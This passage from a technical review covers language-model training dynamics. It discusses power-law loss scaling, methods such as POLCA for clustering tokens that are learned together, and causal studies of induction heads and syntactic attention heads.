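A model can use a correlation only if the training text is long enough to reveal it. In a text of P tokens, random variation blurs any estimated correlation by an amount proportional to 1/√P. Setting n^(−β) equal to this gives the greatest distance at which the model can still detect a correlation:

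n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly makes good use of all the context within that distance, its loss is close to the entropy at n*, and therefore

L − H_∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which predict an exponent of 0.185. Doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much text (2^1.76) and lowers the excess loss by about 20%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94 predict an exponent of 0.141.

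They tested the predictions by training GPT-2-style models on different amounts of text, and the average losses fell at about the predicted rates. In a stricter test, they measured the loss separately after n = 1, 2, 3 and more tokens of context. The resulting loss curves differ widely, but they largely coincided after rescaling the amount of text by n^(2β) and the loss by n^(−γ), as the theory predicts. The researchers also checked the assumption that models quickly learn to use the available context. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the remaining error shrank faster than the average loss, as the theory requires.

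The evidence covers only fairly short contexts, because even the largest training sets allowed models to use only a few tens of tokens. It also comes from separate models trained on different amounts of text, not from the checkpoints of one run. The formula has no adjustable constants, but γ comes from the losses of trained models, because counting cannot give the entropy for long contexts. Other kinds of network gave similar values, which makes it more likely that γ describes the text and not the model.

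This account fits with the idea that learning times shape the average. Each context length n has a threshold amount of text, proportional to n^(2β), so tokens that depend on longer contexts should be learned later. Wang and colleagues found the same order in their learning times. However, the theory does not require single tokens to improve in steps, and it explains late learning differently from the quantization hypothesis. Michaud and colleagues argue that a model learns a skill late because few tokens need it, while Cagnetta and colleagues argue that it learns a dependency late because the correlation is too weak to detect in a smaller text. Both explanations could apply to the same token, since a clue that rarely matters also produces only a weak correlation.

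### A power law from the network itself

A more direct conflict comes from work that traces the power law to the softmax, the calculation that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, found that a simple network with a softmax can produce a power law even when the data contain none. The softmax gives nearly all the probability to one option only if its score is far above the others, so the network must keep increasing the overall scale of its scores, B, to make confident predictions.

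Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, explain the effect in terms of close calls. Suppose that the two highest scores in some context differ by B · δ, where δ is the gap before scaling. The context adds much to the loss only while B · δ is below about 1. If gaps of every size occur, right down to zero, the share of contexts still in that state is proportional to 1/B, and so is the average loss. Gradient descent increases B at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which gives

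L ∝ 1/B

dB/dt ∝ 1/B²

B ∝ t^(1/3)

L ∝ t^(−1/3)

Time t here is the sum of the learning rates so far, not the number of steps. In Pythia and OLMo models, the part of the loss that training can remove did fall with exponents close to 1/3. The first of the two papers attributes this to the softmax that produces the final probabilities, while the second attributes it to the softmax in the attention heads, where some scores kept growing at roughly the predicted rate after the final layer's scores had stopped.

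This explanation is based on training dynamics, the kind that Wang and colleagues reject, but it also depends on averaging over contexts that the model settles at different times. The model settles a context with gap δ when B reaches about 1/δ, at a time proportional to 1/δ³. Because training dynamics can determine learning times in this way, explanations based on the two are not strict alternatives.

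The accounts do predict different individual curves. In the formula that Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore use, the loss on one context falls gradually, from 90% to 10% of its initial value as training time increases about 4,000-fold. If the narrow drops in real token curves are genuine, growing scores alone cannot explain them. This is another reason to check the sigmoid fits against gradual curves with realistic noise.

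The accounts also disagree about what could change the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues predict that it varies with the text, while Michaud and colleagues predict that it varies with the frequencies of quanta. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that it is fixed at 1/3 for a wide range of data, and that the data mainly change the constant in front of the power law. A measured exponent of 1/3 would not prove them right, because quanta with c = 0.5 would give the same value.

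Published exponents are hard to compare because they depend heavily on how researchers treat the floor. In the table of steps above, the loss above the floor has an exponent of 0.5. Fitting a power law to the loss between times 1 and 64 without subtracting the floor gives about 0.2. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore raise this objection to the data analysis of Cagnetta and colleagues, whose exponents are well below 1/3. Cagnetta and colleagues also studied a different situation, in which the amount of text was the limiting factor, whereas the one-third law concerns the amount of training with a continuing supply of new text.

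The arithmetic experiment is some evidence against a fixed exponent, since an even mix of difficulties gave a nearly straight line. But the one-third law applies only while a model's scores are large and still far from their final size, and nobody has shown that this was true in that experiment. A fairer test would train the same network, in a single pass, on several large texts with different values of γ/(2β), and estimate the floor for each. The exponents should differ predictably between texts if the statistics of language set them, and should all be close to 1/3 if the softmax does.

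## How can tokens that are learned together be found?

Researchers group tokens by the shape of their loss curves, by their gradients, or by both. Loss curves take little compute to collect, but on their own they separate only broad categories. POLCA, which combines the two, has also picked out a narrower skill, carrying digits when adding numbers, but only in a small model and with much more compute.

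A group of tokens is better evidence than a single token, partly because the mean of their curves is less noisy. Wang and colleagues describe the noise in their single-token curves as substantial, and they picked 50 examples with a strong signal to show the drops. If 100 tokens each have independent noise of 0.5 bits, the noise in their mean is only 0.05 bits, so a shared drop is easier to see. A shared drop also suggests a shared cause, such as a grammar rule the model has just learned.

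But timing alone is a weak clue. If a million tokens have learning times spread evenly over 100 intervals, 10,000 tokens improve in each interval, most of them for unrelated reasons. Timing can also separate related tokens, because a token that depends on several skills may improve alongside one group early in training and another group later.

### Clustering the loss curves directly

The simplest method treats each curve as a list of losses, one per checkpoint, and groups lists that are close together. A common algorithm for this is k-means, which starts with k trial curves, assigns every real curve to the nearest one, replaces each trial curve with the mean of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Wang and colleagues released the curves of a million tokens from a fairly large model, so anyone can try this.

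*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) tested the method on an artificial reasoning task in which the skill behind every example was known. The researchers did ten runs with different random mixtures of skills and recorded the loss on every example at 120 checkpoints per run. K-means clustering of these losses recovered the correct skill for 61.0% of the examples, compared with 38.4% when clustering the trained model's internal representations of the same examples.

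The varied mixtures probably helped, because a model should learn a skill sooner in a run where it is common. Two skills learned at the same time in one run can therefore be learned at different times in another. But the researchers had to know the skills in order to vary how common each one was. With web text they could vary the share of books or code instead, but that might mostly separate tokens by source.

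In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) clustered the loss curves of individual tokens from a single training run. They trained a three-layer transformer with about 9 million weights to add two three-digit numbers, and tracked its loss on 1,250 test sums, each with a four-digit answer, for a total of 5,000 tokens. The clusters largely matched each digit's position in the answer, because the model learned the positions at different times.

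The clusters did not separate the digits that involve a carry. In 268 + 154 = 422, for example, the model must carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens, and another from the tens to the hundreds. No cluster had more than 51.4% carries, which is about what chance would give, since with random digits 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits receive a carry. In a model trained on English, clustering the loss curves revealed only one fairly simple skill, continuing a noun that the tokenizer had split into pieces.

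### Grouping tokens by their gradients

The gradient of the loss on a token is the list of slopes with respect to every weight. It shows directly whether training on one token would help with another. A small step of gradient descent on token i, with learning rate η, changes the loss on token j by approximately

−η · (gᵢ · gⱼ)

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the two gradients and the dot stands for multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, a step that improves one prediction also improves the other. Michaud and colleagues used this similarity as a rough sign that a model predicts two tokens with the same internal parts, in a method they call quanta discovery from gradients:

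1. They chose 10,000 tokens in context that a small Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, which means a probability above 90%. The model has 19 million weights, not counting embeddings.
2. They calculated the gradient for each token, using only the weights in the attention and MLP layers, and scaled every gradient to length 1.
3. They calculated the cosine similarity c of every pair of gradients and converted it to 1 − arccos(c)/π. Identical directions score 1, directions 60 degrees apart score 0.67, and directions at right angles score 0.5.
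4. They divided the tokens into 400 groups with spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links in a network and cuts the network where the links are weak.

One cluster consisted of different number tokens that each continued a sequence. In a separate model trained on TinyStories, one cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a", another contained commas after opening phrases such as "A few moments later", and a third contained nouns that the story had already mentioned.

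Most clusters in the Pythia model involved predicting a single token. Michaud and colleagues looked through them and judged that the predictions within a cluster usually shared a reason as well as a token, but some clusters were incoherent. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* objects that researchers have to discover quanta after the fact, and that the quanta they find often don't correspond to skills a person could interpret.

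The method also assigns each token to one cluster, which is appropriate only if each prediction depends on a single quantum. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption probably unrealistic. They chose well-predicted tokens partly because they thought such tokens were more likely to satisfy it. The results therefore provide little evidence about the poorly predicted tokens that make up most of the average loss. The researchers also left out tokens the model could predict by copying a phrase from earlier in the passage, because these were very common and clustered badly.

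Michaud and colleagues also compared the cluster sizes with their theory. If quanta explain how loss falls with model size, a cluster's size should be roughly proportional to its rank raised to the power −1.08. They measured an exponent of −1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more. On their artificial odd-or-even task, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. Because the method was off by about 0.3 on that task, the agreement for English is weak support for the theory.

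Gradient clustering uses only one checkpoint, which is its biggest limitation for studying learning curves. Two tokens may rely on the same weights at the end of training without having improved at the same time. Plotting the losses of each cluster's tokens across earlier checkpoints would show whether they improved together.

### How POLCA splits up a loss curve

Kangaslahti and colleagues combine gradients with timing. Their method, projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA), splits each change in a token's loss by the direction in which the weights moved. We can picture a model's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training moves the point, and any movement is the sum of movements along perpendicular directions.

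The researchers first choose the directions. At a series of checkpoints, they look for the direction in which the training loss has the greatest curvature, meaning that its slope changes fastest as the weights move. Each new direction must be at right angles to all those already chosen. The idea builds on *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), which found that gradients lie mostly within a small set of high-curvature directions. In the addition experiment, the researchers added one direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50.

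Next, for each token x and direction b, they estimate how much the movement along b between two checkpoints changed the loss:

change ≈ (b · g) × m + ½ · λ · m²

Here g is the gradient of the loss on x at the earlier checkpoint, so b · g is the slope of that loss along b. m is the distance the weights moved along b, and λ is the curvature of the loss on x in that direction. Calculating λ exactly for every token would take too much computation, so the researchers estimate it from the curvature for the whole dataset. Adding up the changes from the start of training gives the token's projected loss curve for that direction.

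Suppose the weights move 0.5 units along each of two directions in each of two intervals. The table gives invented slopes for two tokens and the resulting changes in bits, ignoring curvature.

| | Slope, interval 1 | Change | Slope, interval 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A, direction 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token A, direction 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Token B, direction 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
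| Token B, direction 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The total loss on each token falls by 1 bit per interval, so their ordinary curves are identical. But along direction 1, token A's projected curve goes from 0 to −1 and stays there, while token B's goes from 0 to −0.5 to −1. Token A improves suddenly twice, once in each direction, while token B improves gradually in both. If token A had a curvature of 0.8 along direction 1 in the first interval, the second term would add ½ × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.1 bits, and token A's loss would fall by 0.9 bits instead of 1.

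The researchers then discard any direction along which the mean projected loss rose over the run, because the weights may just be oscillating there. For each remaining direction, they drop the tokens whose projected loss rose and cluster the rest with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves outliers unassigned. Because they cluster each direction separately, a token can belong to several groups.

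Finally, they date each breakthrough by how sharply the projected curve f bends:

bend(t) = [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

with Δ set to 100 steps. Suppose a curve stays at 4 bits, falls by 2 bits per 100 steps and then stays at 0. The bend is −2 where the fall begins and +2 where it ends. The paper's rule takes the largest value and describes it as the start of the breakthrough, but for a falling loss that would be the end unless the sign is reversed. A breakthrough counts as hidden if a cluster's average date comes after the ordinary loss curve has flattened, which in the addition experiment was at step 1,000. The sign therefore matters only for drops that straddle that step.

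### What POLCA found in addition

The clusters again matched digit positions along one direction, and they separated out carries along another, where 90% of the tokens in one cluster involved a carry. The labels are reliable here because the researchers could work out from each sum whether a digit received a carry.

The next table compares POLCA with other ways of making the curves. For each method, it gives the highest share of carries in any cluster and the share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough.

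| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries | Hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss change due to single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with checkpoints in shuffled order | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The comparison with ordinary loss is somewhat unfair. POLCA clusters the tokens again for each direction, so its score is the best of many attempts, while ordinary loss curves allow only one. Chance can't explain a share of 97.3%, because every cluster had to contain at least 150 tokens. The comparison with single weights is fairer because it used the 50 weights that were largest at the end of training, and POLCA still did clearly better. Its purest cluster contained 73.6% of the relevant carries, not counting tokens the algorithm excluded as outliers.

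The random directions are the most informative control. They isolated carries almost as well as the high-curvature directions did, so that result depends little on which directions are used. But they revealed hardly any hidden breakthroughs, so finding those does depend on the choice of directions.

The hidden breakthroughs have two possible explanations. High-curvature directions may expose real events that random directions blur together. Or a direction chosen for its high curvature at one checkpoint may matter only briefly, which would put a step in the projected curve even if the model was improving gradually by moving through one direction after another. Kangaslahti and colleagues note that the breakthroughs don't generally coincide with the checkpoints from which the directions came, which is evidence against the simplest version of the second explanation. Applying POLCA to a task that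 a network is known to learn gradually would be a stronger test.

There is also some doubt about whether learning happens in high-curvature directions. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) trained small image classifiers, then restricted further training to the highest-curvature directions, and the loss stopped falling. When the researchers instead removed those directions from every update, the loss fell as in ordinary training. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that the very highest-curvature directions tend to reflect oscillation, so they collect directions from many checkpoints and discard those that bring no overall improvement. They still regard the best choice of directions as an open question.

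### What POLCA found in English

The English model had three layers and 40 million weights. It read about 115 million tokens of Wikipedia, as much as the models of Chang and colleagues had read after 3,500 of their million steps, so the results concern an early part of what a language model learns. Kangaslahti and colleagues followed 12,600 test tokens along 30 directions and discarded four where the average loss rose.

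To label the clusters, the researchers used a program to tag the part of speech of each token and the three before it. For each of these four positions, they found the smallest set of tags that covered 70% of the cluster. They counted a label as simple if it needed no more than two tags, as in "one token after a punctuation mark". Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. The researchers then looked at each cluster's most frequent tokens and the ten examples closest to its centre, and refined the labels by hand.

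Many clusters matched grammatical constructions. One contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its projected loss dropped suddenly, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

For some pairs of clusters, when the loss on one fell, the loss on the other rose, usually by less. In one such pair, one cluster contained noun phrases in apposition, like "the capital of France" in "Paris, the capital of France, is", and the other contained similar noun phrases that were not in apposition, such as items in a list. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023) describes a similar pattern in an image classifier, where the losses on paired groups of examples moved in opposite directions.

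A likely reason is that both constructions can begin with a name and a comma. If the model assigns more probability to an apposition at that point, it must assign less to a list, until it learns to tell the two apart. POLCA may understate how common such conflicts are, because its filter would remove many lasting trade-offs. The researchers dropped tokens whose projected loss rose along a direction, which on average were 53% of the English tokens per direction.

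### Do the clusters correspond to skills?

The English labels are weaker evidence than the addition labels. They describe the form of the last few tokens, so they cannot show whether the model uses a grammatical rule or has only learned which words follow a comma. The researchers also wrote the final labels after seeing the clusters. It would help to know how often random groups of the same size could also be given a simple label, and whether someone given only the label could pick out new members of the cluster.

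A cluster that looks like one skill can combine several mechanisms. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) applied variants of gradient clustering to a small Pythia model and traced the internal features behind the predictions. In a cluster about continuing sequences, the predictions relied partly on features for succession in general and partly on features that recognize a specific repeated pattern, such as a second "A" in a text where "A3" appeared earlier. In a cluster about predicting "to", one feature responded to words that can take an infinitive, while another responded to the object of a verb or preposition.

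Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, offer better evidence that clusters can reflect more than surface form. They made small random changes to the weights of a trained 14-million-parameter Pythia model and measured how the loss on each token varied together with the behaviour of each attention head. They then used these responses to group 780,000 tokens in context into 510 clusters. An opening bracket in a function call fell into a different cluster from one that introduces a multiple-choice option, although the token is the same. Different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign fell into one cluster.

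A language model wrote the labels for these clusters, and the researchers reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted over 90% of their members. About half of the 510 clusters also matched features that another interpretability method had found in a larger Pythia model. The clusters remained distinct when Gordon and colleagues recalculated the responses in models of up to 1.4 billion weights. Like gradient clustering, however, the method describes a finished model, so it would have to be repeated at earlier checkpoints to show when the model learned anything.

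Changing the model is a more direct test. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) studied a Gemma model with 4 billion weights, further trained on 5,000 instructions and responses. Rosser expressed each response's gradient as a sum of a few shared directions, or atoms, so one response could belong to several groups. Moving the weights along one atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the other way lowered it to zero. Only 43 of the 500 atoms passed even a low threshold for similarity between their members' gradients, and the bulleted-list atom barely did. The similarity of gradients within a group is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the group's direction affects the model.

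A comparable test for POLCA would be to move a model's weights back along one direction and check whether the loss rises mainly on the tokens in the matching cluster. Repeating the whole analysis with another seed would also help. The clusters of tokens can be matched between runs, although the directions can't, because two networks can do the same thing with differently arranged weights.

Such checks are difficult in large models because they take so much computation and storage. In the addition experiment, measuring 5,000 tokens every 20 steps for 10,000 steps takes 2.5 million token gradients, whereas ordinary loss curves need none. Storing 50 directions for a model with a billion weights would take 50 billion numbers, and finding those directions would take further computation. Random directions would take less computation and might be enough to find groups, but the addition results suggest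 they would miss most late breakthroughs. Larger models may also have too few checkpoints to give clear projected curves.

Minniti and colleagues tried a related method on a transformer that learned to write numbers in English words from 300 examples. For each prediction, they calculated how much each stretch of training had helped, then looked for groups of predictions that benefited at the same times. This gave 13 candidate quanta. They built a second model from these, with about a third as many weights, and its top choice matched the original's 84.7% of the time.

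Minniti and colleagues also checked their labels more strictly than Kangaslahti and colleagues did. They used some of the data to choose a description for each of the second model's 39 parts, then tested the descriptions on the rest, and 23 passed their threshold for a good match. However, naming numbers follows a short list of known rules, and they have not yet tested the method on ordinary text.

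## Do sudden improvements mark new mechanisms inside the network?

Some sudden improvements coincide with the formation of new parts inside the network. In the best-studied case, the induction head, experiments on small models show that the new part causes much of the improvement. Timing alone can't establish this, so researchers have to remove the part or stop it from forming. Such tests have narrowed several early conclusions based on timing.

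### How an induction head works

An induction head repeats sequences from earlier in the text. Take a passage about a family called the Dursleys, whose name splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". Few words that start with "D" continue with "urs", so a bigram model would hardly ever predict it. A transformer that has already met the name in the passage can do so with two attention heads in different layers:

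1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of the first "urs" now holds the information that "D" came before.
2. When "D" appears again, the induction head in a later layer compares it with the information stored at every earlier position. The match is at "urs", so the head attends there and raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

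The same two steps then lead from "urs" to "leys". One layer is not enough because an attention head scores a position using only the information already there, and before step 1 the position of "urs" contains no information about its neighbour.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, saw signs of a different circuit in GPT-2. Its first head copies the location of the earlier "D", and its second head attends to the position after it. Both circuits make the same prediction, so a learning curve could not show which one a model uses.

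The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Researchers therefore test for induction heads with a random sequence, often 50 tokens long, repeated once. For each token in the second copy, they measure how much of a head's attention goes to the token that followed it in the first copy. The average is the head's prefix-matching score, which is 1 if all of the head's attention always goes to that token.

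### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic followed the training of 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion weights. To measure how much each model gained from a longer context, they took the difference between its average loss on the 500th token of a text and its average loss on the 50th. They call this difference the in-context learning score.

The gain from context was less than 0.15 nats (0.2 bits) until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4 nats (0.6 bits), and it stayed there for the rest of training. High prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window. The average loss also briefly fell faster, leaving a small bump in the curve. Models with one layer had no induction heads, no bump and little gain from context.

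The researchers also compared the models' predictions token by token. At each checkpoint, they recorded the loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these sets of losses differ most, to draw each training run as a path on a two-dimensional plot. For models with more than one layer, the path turned sharply during the window. So the change affected both the models' average loss and which tokens they predicted well.

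One new mechanism can make the loss drop suddenly on some tokens and rise suddenly on others. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the loss on "leys" in a repeated "The Dursleys" dropped sharply. The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and the model now predicted it again.

The average is usually smooth because tokens improve at different times, but at the bump a great many improve at once. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that 31.7% of the tokens in the training text complete a pair already seen in the same context, so an induction head could predict them.

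### Removing the heads and moving the bump

The coincidence could have another cause. A network may first learn to combine heads from different layers during this window, which would allow induction heads and other useful circuits to form together. The timing was also imprecise for the larger models, which had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each. Olsson and colleagues therefore intervened in two ways.

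First, they changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to build. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. In the modified models, the key at position j became a mixture:

new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j − 1)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. Each key can now include information about the preceding token, so the circuit no longer needs a separate previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. A shared cause such as learning to combine layers could not explain the result in a one-layer model.

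Second, they removed attention heads one at a time and measured the score again. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of the gain from context depended on induction heads. For most other heads, removal increased the gain. The researchers suggest that this damaged ordinary prediction, which left more tokens for copying to help with. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean a better model.

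"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades its evidence for two claims, that induction heads are responsible for some of the in-context learning and that they are responsible for most of it.

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

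The grades drop for large models because the researchers did not remove heads from them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) partly fills this gap. It tested models on artificial token sequences whose patterns they had to pick up from the context. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect on any of them.

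### When do induction heads form?

The shared window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not a constant of language-model training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of sequences per batch, B, and the number of tokens per sequence, C. The number of steps before induction heads start to form was approximately

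U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Model size made no significant difference. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps with a batch of 16 and 780 steps with a batch of 512. The smaller batch takes more steps but fewer tokens, 46 million compared with 407 million for the larger one. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights.

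This could explain why Olsson and colleagues' models changed together. Early in training, they all read about a million tokens per step and had the same context length. But with their settings, the formula predicts the change at about 0.4 billion tokens, whereas it happened at 2.5 billion. Their learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have caused part of the delay.

Aoyama and colleagues also selected training text by how often it repeated pairs of tokens. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but did not significantly change when the rise began. When only 30% of the text chunks contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. Induction heads therefore depend on repetition, which is common in ordinary prose and code.

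### Is copying the basis of other in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues had suggested, more broadly, that induction heads might be behind most in-context learning in large models. "In-context learning" has two meanings. One is the drop in loss from earlier to later tokens in a text, which they measured. The other is few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task, such as giving the capital of a country, from a few examples in its prompt.

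In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. A function-vector head compactly encodes the task. To find these heads, the researchers gave a model examples with shuffled answers, inserted a head's average output from correct examples, and checked whether this made the right answer more likely.

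Some heads score highly on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt left the top heads of one kind in place when they removed heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it greatly. Except in the smaller models, the loss difference between late and early tokens depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads.

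Timing alone would have suggested that induction heads drive few-shot learning. In Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when few-shot accuracy started to rise, whereas function-vector heads appeared only at around step 16,000. Both results could be correct if induction heads supported the early gains and function-vector heads took over later. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

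Removing a part from a finished model shows whether that model uses it. Researchers have to intervene during training to find out whether learning required the part. Şahin and colleagues did this by training a model with a billion weights in the ordinary way and another with no loss on any token that completed a repeated pair. The second model still received those tokens as input but was not trained to predict them.

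By step 5,000, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence with 93.7% accuracy, and the altered one with 13.3%. A third model, for which the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random, reached 93.5%, so the altered model copied poorly because of which tokens they left out, not how many.

The altered model had no sudden transition. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, most of them abruptly. In the altered model, only one head did, and it took about 1,800 steps. The altered model still learned few-shot tasks whose answers are not in the prompt, at about the same time as the ordinary model. Across 34 tasks, with examples chosen so that none had the same answer as the test question, its accuracy was 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model.

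This kind of few-shot learning therefore does not require a sudden jump in copying. Weak induction heads may still play a role, because the altered model had some. The main comparison used only one seed, although two further runs and a model with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the loss difference using only tokens that a model could not predict by copying. The sudden rise disappeared even in the ordinary model. Olsson and colleagues had found a real mechanism behind the bump, but the bump mostly reflects copying and is weak evidence of when other uses of context develop.

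### Attention to grammar in a masked model

A second case comes from the masked model BERT. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that specialize in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", one head might connect "nests" with "builds", and another might connect it with "ugly". The researchers called this syntactic attention structure and measured it by how often the strongest attention links matched a grammarian's analysis of the sentence.

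In all three runs, BERT's average loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of this drop. Soon afterwards, accuracy improved abruptly on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. Chen and colleagues dated each change by the sharpest bend in its curve, as POLCA does.

The order suggests that the structure makes the grammatical ability possible. To test this, they added a term to the loss:

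total loss = ordinary loss + λ · (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ penalizes the structure and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

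Penalizing the structure throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, but their results support a weaker conclusion. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so the penalized model kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over chance. The penalty also makes it harder for the model to use information from related words at all, which could lower its accuracy whether or not specialized heads matter. Rewarding the structure left accuracy unchanged and made the loss much worse.

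When the penalty blocked the structure, the loss dropped early, at around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to an alternative strategy that normally competes with the structure. Lifting the penalty at step 3,000 led to a slightly lower loss than ordinary training, but the difference was no longer significant after longer runs. Lifting it during the alternative strategy's transition produced the worst models. After a longer penalty, the spike in attention structure did not occur.

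These results may not apply to autoregressive models, which have no access to later tokens and whose average loss shows no comparable drop. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) treats the appearance of induction heads and of syntactic attention as one early transition, but the causal evidence for syntax heads in autoregressive models is mixed. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) intervened on heads that attend from verbs to their subjects. This affected grammatical predictions significantly more than intervening on random heads did, but on only one of two measures. The study concludes that grammatical information also reaches the output by other routes. The experiment used fully trained models, so it does not show whether the heads matter during training.

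### Can the parts change while the behaviour stays the same?

Most studies of mechanisms cover only a finished model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) checked whether findings from one also hold at earlier checkpoints and in models of other sizes. They studied four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, over 300 billion tokens of training.

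For each task and checkpoint, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between heads and MLPs that could maintain at least 80% of the model's normal performance on its own. To test a set, they replaced the signals on all other connections with signals from a misleading input.

One task uses sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If John and Mary have gone to a shop and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". In the Pythia model with 160 million weights, the finished circuit works in three steps:

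1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. A second group of heads uses this to steer attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, while another group lowers the score of the repeated name.

In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, in line with the earlier findings. Name-mover heads followed at 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the task. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any sooner, perhaps because the necessary heads did not form earlier.

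Individual heads did not always keep the same function. In the same model, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another head, which specialized in continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost that function towards the end of training, just as a head in a later layer was acquiring it. Performance on the tasks stayed about the same throughout.

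Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the overall procedure for the "Mary" task had also changed. They measured how much of each step's effect came from the expected group of heads. These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they did not shift dramatically once the circuit had formed. Models with up to 2.8 billion weights used much the same procedure, with small differences. For example, all except the model with 160 million weights also used heads that detect repeated names directly.

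This is good evidence that a procedure can persist even when the heads that carry it out change. But the researchers identified the procedure in the model at the end of training and then looked for it at earlier stages, so they could have missed another procedure running alongside it. They also warn that harder tasks, with more possible solutions, might give different results. In the circuit for choosing "he" or "she", the set of components sometimes changed substantially even late in training.

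Heads may also persist as a model grows. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studied a model with 3 billion weights that began with four layers and grew during training by copying them. At the end, its 12 strongest induction heads all came from four heads in the original layers. Early copying steps disrupted the heads' behaviour, but it soon recovered.

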